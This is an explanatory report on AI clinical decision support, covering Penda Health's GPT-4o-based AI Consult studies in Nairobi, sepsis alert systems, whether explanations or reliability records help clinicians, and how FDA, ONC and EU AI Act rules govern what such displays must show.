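Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda's first language-model assistant, in 2024, gave feedback when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in only about 60 per cent of visits. The second version of AI Consult, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician completes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. GPT-4o reviews that part and returns one of three signals.

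| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concern | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concern | Open it or ignore it |
| Red pop-up | Serious concern | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

With tiered alerts, the model gives a reason and a suggested action along with its signal, and the clinician can disagree. The urgency of the problem determines whether the clinician has to read anything. A layered display also hides detail, but the clinician always decides whether to open it.

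*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much depended on small choices. Before the designers added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Red alerts about incomplete patient histories were so frequent that the team relaxed the threshold. Acknowledging one red alert could set off another. When many clinicians used the system at once, it became too slow to be useful, so engineers reworked it until the average answer took less than three seconds. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower models because advice is awkward to follow if it arrives after the clinician has explained the plan to the patient.

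From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The comparison covered 39,579 visits, with 57 clinicians using the tool and 49 working without it. (The paper's main figure of 39,849 doesn't match its group totals and is probably a mistake.) Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates below cover the main period, from March onwards, and are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

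| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction, main period | Relative reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The raters judged visits from written records alone. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement, particularly in patient histories, may reflect better notes rather than better care. Doctors who rated the same visit also had only fair agreement on whether it contained an error.

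### What changed after the active rollout

Penda could measure how clinicians responded to alerts because the software also ran silently for the control group and logged the alerts they would have seen. In the first month, a serious problem remained at the end of 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups, so clinicians were often not seeing red alerts or not acting on them. In March, Penda appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in training sessions, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of these visits then fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the software and stayed at about 40 per cent in the control group.

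Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. In the group with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while in the control group it barely changed.

Korom and colleagues credit much of the progress to the active rollout. They may be right, but engineers had also made the software faster and more reliable by then. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4 to 13 per cent, but the two estimates have overlapping intervals, so the increase could be partly due to chance. The results suggest that the same basic design of colours and reasons can have different effects depending on whether it works reliably and whether managers support it.

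In the first month, a clinician with access to AI Consult saw an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who later died. The tool generated several red alerts recommending oxygen, but a display fault at that stage sometimes kept red alerts off the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

The tool may also have made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without it. The tool helped to avoid one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which amounts to roughly 48 extra minutes per treatment error avoided, although it also helped to avoid other kinds of error in that time. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

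### The later randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or dying.

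Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

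NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) emphasises a more favourable result. An expert panel rated 2,000 records and judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often in the group with the tool. As in the earlier study, the ratings were based on what clinicians had written down.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered their choice unjustified 72 per cent of the time. Underreliance was therefore the more common problem, even though clinicians had to acknowledge the reason given with each red alert. Unlike in the earlier rollout, nobody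 offered incentives to follow the advice.

The longer visits did not recur. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so it is uncertain how much time the tool adds.

### Nobody randomised the explanation

| System | Reasons for each prediction | What researchers randomised | What else could account for the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | None | Nothing | The nurse's work, training, treatment tracking |
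| TREWS | Stars beside readings | Nothing | Doctors' own suspicions, timing of alerts, training |
| AI Consult, first study | Written reason and action | Clinicians within each clinic | The advice itself, coaching, faster software |
| AI Consult, trial | Written reason and action | Clinicians | The advice itself, the colours |

None of these studies compared the same system with and without its explanation. Both AI Consult studies randomised access to the whole tool, so they measured the combined effect of the model's advice, the signals and the reasons. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a sepsis alert in Thailand that had the same limitation. With the alert, 68 per cent of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 per cent under usual care.

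The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run with Penda's software. Half the clinicians could see the red signal, the reason and the suggested action, while the other half saw the same display without the reason. If clinicians now at least partly follow 77 per cent of red alerts, about 3,000 alerts would probably be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. Penda's clinics might produce that many in a few weeks.

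Finding out whether the reasons increase overreliance would take much longer. If 4 per cent of red alerts contain bad advice, 3,000 alerts include only about 120 such cases, or 60 in each group. Researchers would need tens of thousands of alerts, and experts to judge them, to detect a modest increase in the share of bad advice that clinicians follow.

### Can a record of reliability replace an explanation?

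Sendak and colleagues compare a prediction model to a laboratory test. Doctors rely on blood results without knowing exactly how the analyser works, because they know roughly how often the test is wrong and because regulators check laboratories. Sendak and colleagues argue that doctors could use a sepsis model in the same way if it had a comparable record. The argument has some support, since TREWS users described their trust in similar terms and several experiments suggest that giving reasons can make wrong advice more convincing. A published record is also an explanation in the broad sense, because clinicians can use it to judge how far to rely on the system. The disagreement is over whether they also need reasons for each prediction.

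Clinicians can't judge how often a system is right from personal experience alone. In the TREWS study, 1,965 clinicians evaluated alerts for 28,243 visits, an average of about 14 each over up to two years. About four of those 14 would have been for patients with sepsis. Someone who has seen four correct alerts out of 14 can't tell whether the system is right 15 per cent of the time or 50. Clinicians may also never learn what happened to a patient whose alert they dismissed. The hospital therefore has to collect the results and show them to staff, and do so again when the model or the patients change.

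Even a good record describes an average, which may not apply to an unusual patient. Suppose that 600 of a hospital's last 2,000 sepsis alerts were correct, or 30 per cent. If 100 of those alerts were for patients who had just had bowel surgery, and only 10 of the 100 were correct, a ward nurse who relied on the overall figure for such a patient would think the alert three times as likely to be correct as it was. The comparison with laboratory tests is weakest here, because doctors learn what can make a common test misleading. They know, for example, that a seizure can raise lactate without any infection, but nobody has given the nurse similar information about the model.

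The hospital could publish separate figures for surgical patients, which would help a good deal. But some patients are unusual in several ways at once, and the records may contain nobody like them.

A reason for the individual prediction can help with such a patient if it shows what the model missed. One clinician at Penda complained that AI Consult gave red alerts for injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". If the alert recommends tablets and its written reason doesn't mention the vomiting, the clinician can see the mistake and override the alert. Knowing that 92 per cent of red alerts contain reasonable advice would push her towards following the alert.

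Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. Doctors using TREWS were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis, despite the stars on the page. Henry and colleagues suggest teaching staff about less typical forms of sepsis, which might help more than adding another chart to the display.

Sometimes an unusual patient has a sign that the clinician can check directly. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi was examining an infant when she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a sound that can indicate a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch it and believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. She could hear the sound herself without knowing how GPT-4o works or how often it is right, though one case can't show how often this happens.

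## What regulators require displays to show

Regulation limits how freely hospitals and software companies can choose between explaining each prediction and publishing the model's overall record. American device law gives developers an incentive to explain predictions, a separate American rule requires them to disclose facts about the model, and the European Union plans to require some of both. But the American disclosure requirement ends on 28 December 2026, and the European requirements for medical devices do not start until August 2028.

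### An exemption for software that explains itself

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device in 2016, so developers can sell it without FDA review. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), covers the four conditions for this exclusion:

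- The software does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

Under the review condition, explanations can help keep software out of device regulation. The condition concerns what the software enables and what the developer intends, so software can meet it even if nurses never open the explanation. A display that explained only high-confidence advice might not meet it, because professionals couldn't review the basis for the other advice.

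In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V wrote plausible reasons for wrong diagnoses, and lay people did worse with its explanations than with any other display. A developer could offer similar explanations as the "basis" of advice drawn from a patient's record, and so avoid the regulatory review that might have exposed the problem.

The FDA expects more than a list of reasons. According to a summary by CITI Program, a research-training provider, this includes the data behind the model and whether they represent the intended patients, the results of clinical validation, and known limitations. The output should also show which patient factors the software used and any missing or unusual inputs. Attribution bars show only some of this information.

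### Urgent decisions and the 2026 revision

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, however well it explained its output, because it failed the condition about supporting a professional's decisions. The agency was worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It expected this bias to be stronger when software gives a single answer and when the user has no time to consider anything else.

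The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, the agency moved its discussion of urgency and automation bias to the review condition. The FDA will now consider the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when judging whether the software meets that condition, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. In at least one place, according to the same analysis, the guidance still has the old position, possibly by oversight.

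The new arrangement is more logical because advice to take blood cultures is a recommendation whether the nurse has a minute or a day, but a minute may be too short to review the basis for it. The change also lets developers argue that clinicians can check some explanations in seconds, such as a single timestamped laboratory value.

That argument is unlikely to exempt a sepsis alert from regulation as a device. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, another law firm's summary, concludes that software for time-critical decisions remains a device. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post on the guidance's examples, says that risk calculators for long-term outcomes can qualify for the exemption, but software that detects sepsis or stroke from real-time data can't.

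The other main change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Greenberg Traurig points out that this is an enforcement decision that the agency can reverse, and the National Law Review analysis notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

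The radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a list of five options than in the other formats. Harder cases may partly explain this, but it is still a reason not to count a list as a safeguard, even if the old preference for several options was plausibly meant to keep clinicians thinking.

DocNotes expects the revision to meaningfully expand what software can do without FDA oversight, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation. For sepsis alerts, Covington seems to be right. However, guidance only states the agency's view of the law and does not bind developers, so a hospital can't assume that the FDA has reviewed every sepsis score on the market.

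### Facts about the model, required and then dropped

Since January 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 has required certified electronic records software with a predictive tool to offer users 31 facts about that tool, called "source attributes". The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the attributes, which include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its accuracy and how the developer will monitor it. People often call the collection a model card.

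These facts describe the whole model, not an individual prediction, and they don't have to be on the main screen. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says developers can provide the plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so a button marked "About this model" is enough.

According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, developers must supply the attributes only for predictive tools that they provide as part of a certified product. A hospital that builds its own model, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch, does not have this duty, although Duke still wrote a one-page fact sheet.

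ONC's new rule, HTI-5, drops this requirement, removing the 31 attributes and a related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, developers will also no longer have to review and update this information, and federal certification audits will no longer cover whether they monitor a model for declining accuracy. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, lists its main effective date as 28 December. The model card is therefore still legally required in early December, but only for a few more weeks.

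According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all 21 criteria the rule removes or revises, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

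Most commenters opposed the removal, and some argued that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. This is a strong reply, because a card that clinicians rarely open at the bedside can still be useful to a purchasing committee. ONC would have had better grounds for removal if it had shown that committees didn't use the cards either.

ONC accepted a similar argument about security. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the agency proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after healthcare providers objected that they would have to check for the security features themselves. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract. The same reasoning applies to model cards, because a hospital cannot discover a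 model's training data by using the software, and a small hospital may find it hard to make the vendor disclose it.

The rule against discrimination is also harder to follow without a model card. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The hospital can see from the attribution bars that the ward's sepsis score uses age, but if the display showed only the score, it would have to ask the vendor.

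HTI-5 also affects usability testing. The "safety-enhanced design" certification requirement has developers test certain functions of records software with users. ONC had proposed abolishing it, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*. Gayed reports that the final rule keeps the requirement but lets developers attest that they meet it instead of running a final laboratory test.

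### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment as a medical device, which makes any AI in it high-risk.

Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for deployers, meaning hospitals rather than individual nurses, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Developers must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's training data and how well it works for particular groups of patients. The article does not prescribe SHAP, heat maps or any other form of explanation.

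Article 14, on human oversight, has more to do with the display. Developers must design the system, including its interface, so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. A developer might try to comply by adding "this score may be wrong" to every alert, but a nurse would probably stop noticing the line within a week.

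Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not list time among these requirements, although a trained nurse may be too busy to check a score.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists individually, such as triaging emergency patients, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A sepsis score on an ordinary ward would normally fall under the later date. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 that these duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, so the requirements for a sepsis score may still change.

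### The ward patient's score under these rules

The table shows how the rules apply to the ward display. The FDA column lists what the agency expects of exempt software, but a sepsis alert would probably count as a device and need FDA review.

| Information | HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | FDA, for exempt software | AI Act, when it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this patient scored 0.38 | Not required | The patient's own factors that the software used | Enough to interpret the score, in any form |
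| A missing or odd lactate result | Not required | Part of the output | No specific duty |
| Training data | Behind a link | Available to the clinician | In the instructions, where appropriate |
| Accuracy | Behind a link | Available to the clinician | In the instructions |
| Who paid for the model | Behind a link | Not expected | Not required |
| Evidence that nurses decide better with the explanation | Not required | Not required | Not required |

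Regulators require very little on the nurse's main screen. Under HTI-1, all the facts about the model can be behind a link. The AI Act might require slightly more, because a score of 0.38 is hard to interpret without the alert threshold of 0.30 beside it. Most of the other information required in Europe can be in a manual kept in a hospital office.

The last row matters most for patients. Regulators of medical devices pay attention to use errors, and manufacturers often test displays with clinicians to find them. But those tests mainly show whether people can read and operate the screen, as the perfusionists did with their prototype. None of the rules specifically requires a comparison of decisions made with and without the explanation, so a developer could meet them all with an explanation that makes nurses follow more wrong advice.

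### Reasons for disclosure apart from accuracy

Transparency may be worth requiring even if it never improves a bedside decision. Suppose the ward patient's blood sample was mixed up with another patient's and she was harmed by treatment she did not need. Investigators would want to know which version of the model produced the 0.38 and which lactate value it used. They could find out from a stored record even if the nurse had never opened the explanation. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and hospitals must normally retain the logs they control for at least six months.

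Records also let outsiders check a system. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to pay for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the approved share rose to 84 per cent after clinicians' review. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public knows this only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, obtained them through a lawsuit. Although this was an insurance system, a hospital could learn as much from a log of the sepsis alerts its doctors overruled.

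Patients may also want an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. This right covers only the uses that the Act lists individually, so a patient whom an AI system ranked in an emergency department could have it, while the patient on the ward probably would not, even though her interest in an explanation is the same.

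The main objection to disclosure rules is that they don't require the disclosed information to be usable. Developers can comply by disclosing 31 facts that nobody reads, and if a regulator responded by requiring all 31 on the main screen, every alert would take longer to read. The objection is strongest for explanations that clinicians are supposed to use during care. It is much weaker for records and model cards, because an investigator or a purchasing committee can spend an hour reading them.

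For those explanations, a regulator could require a test instead of prescribing a format. The developer would show nurses alerts known to be wrong, with and without the explanation, and report how often the nurses followed them. Suppose nurses follow 40 per cent of wrong alerts without the explanation and 30 per cent with it. A trial would need about 710 decisions on wrong alerts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If each nurse judged six wrong alerts, the trial would need about 120 nurses, and probably more because one nurse's decisions tend to be similar. A trial of that size would be a heavy burden for a hospital testing its own model, but a modest one for a company whose sepsis score runs in more than 700 hospitals.
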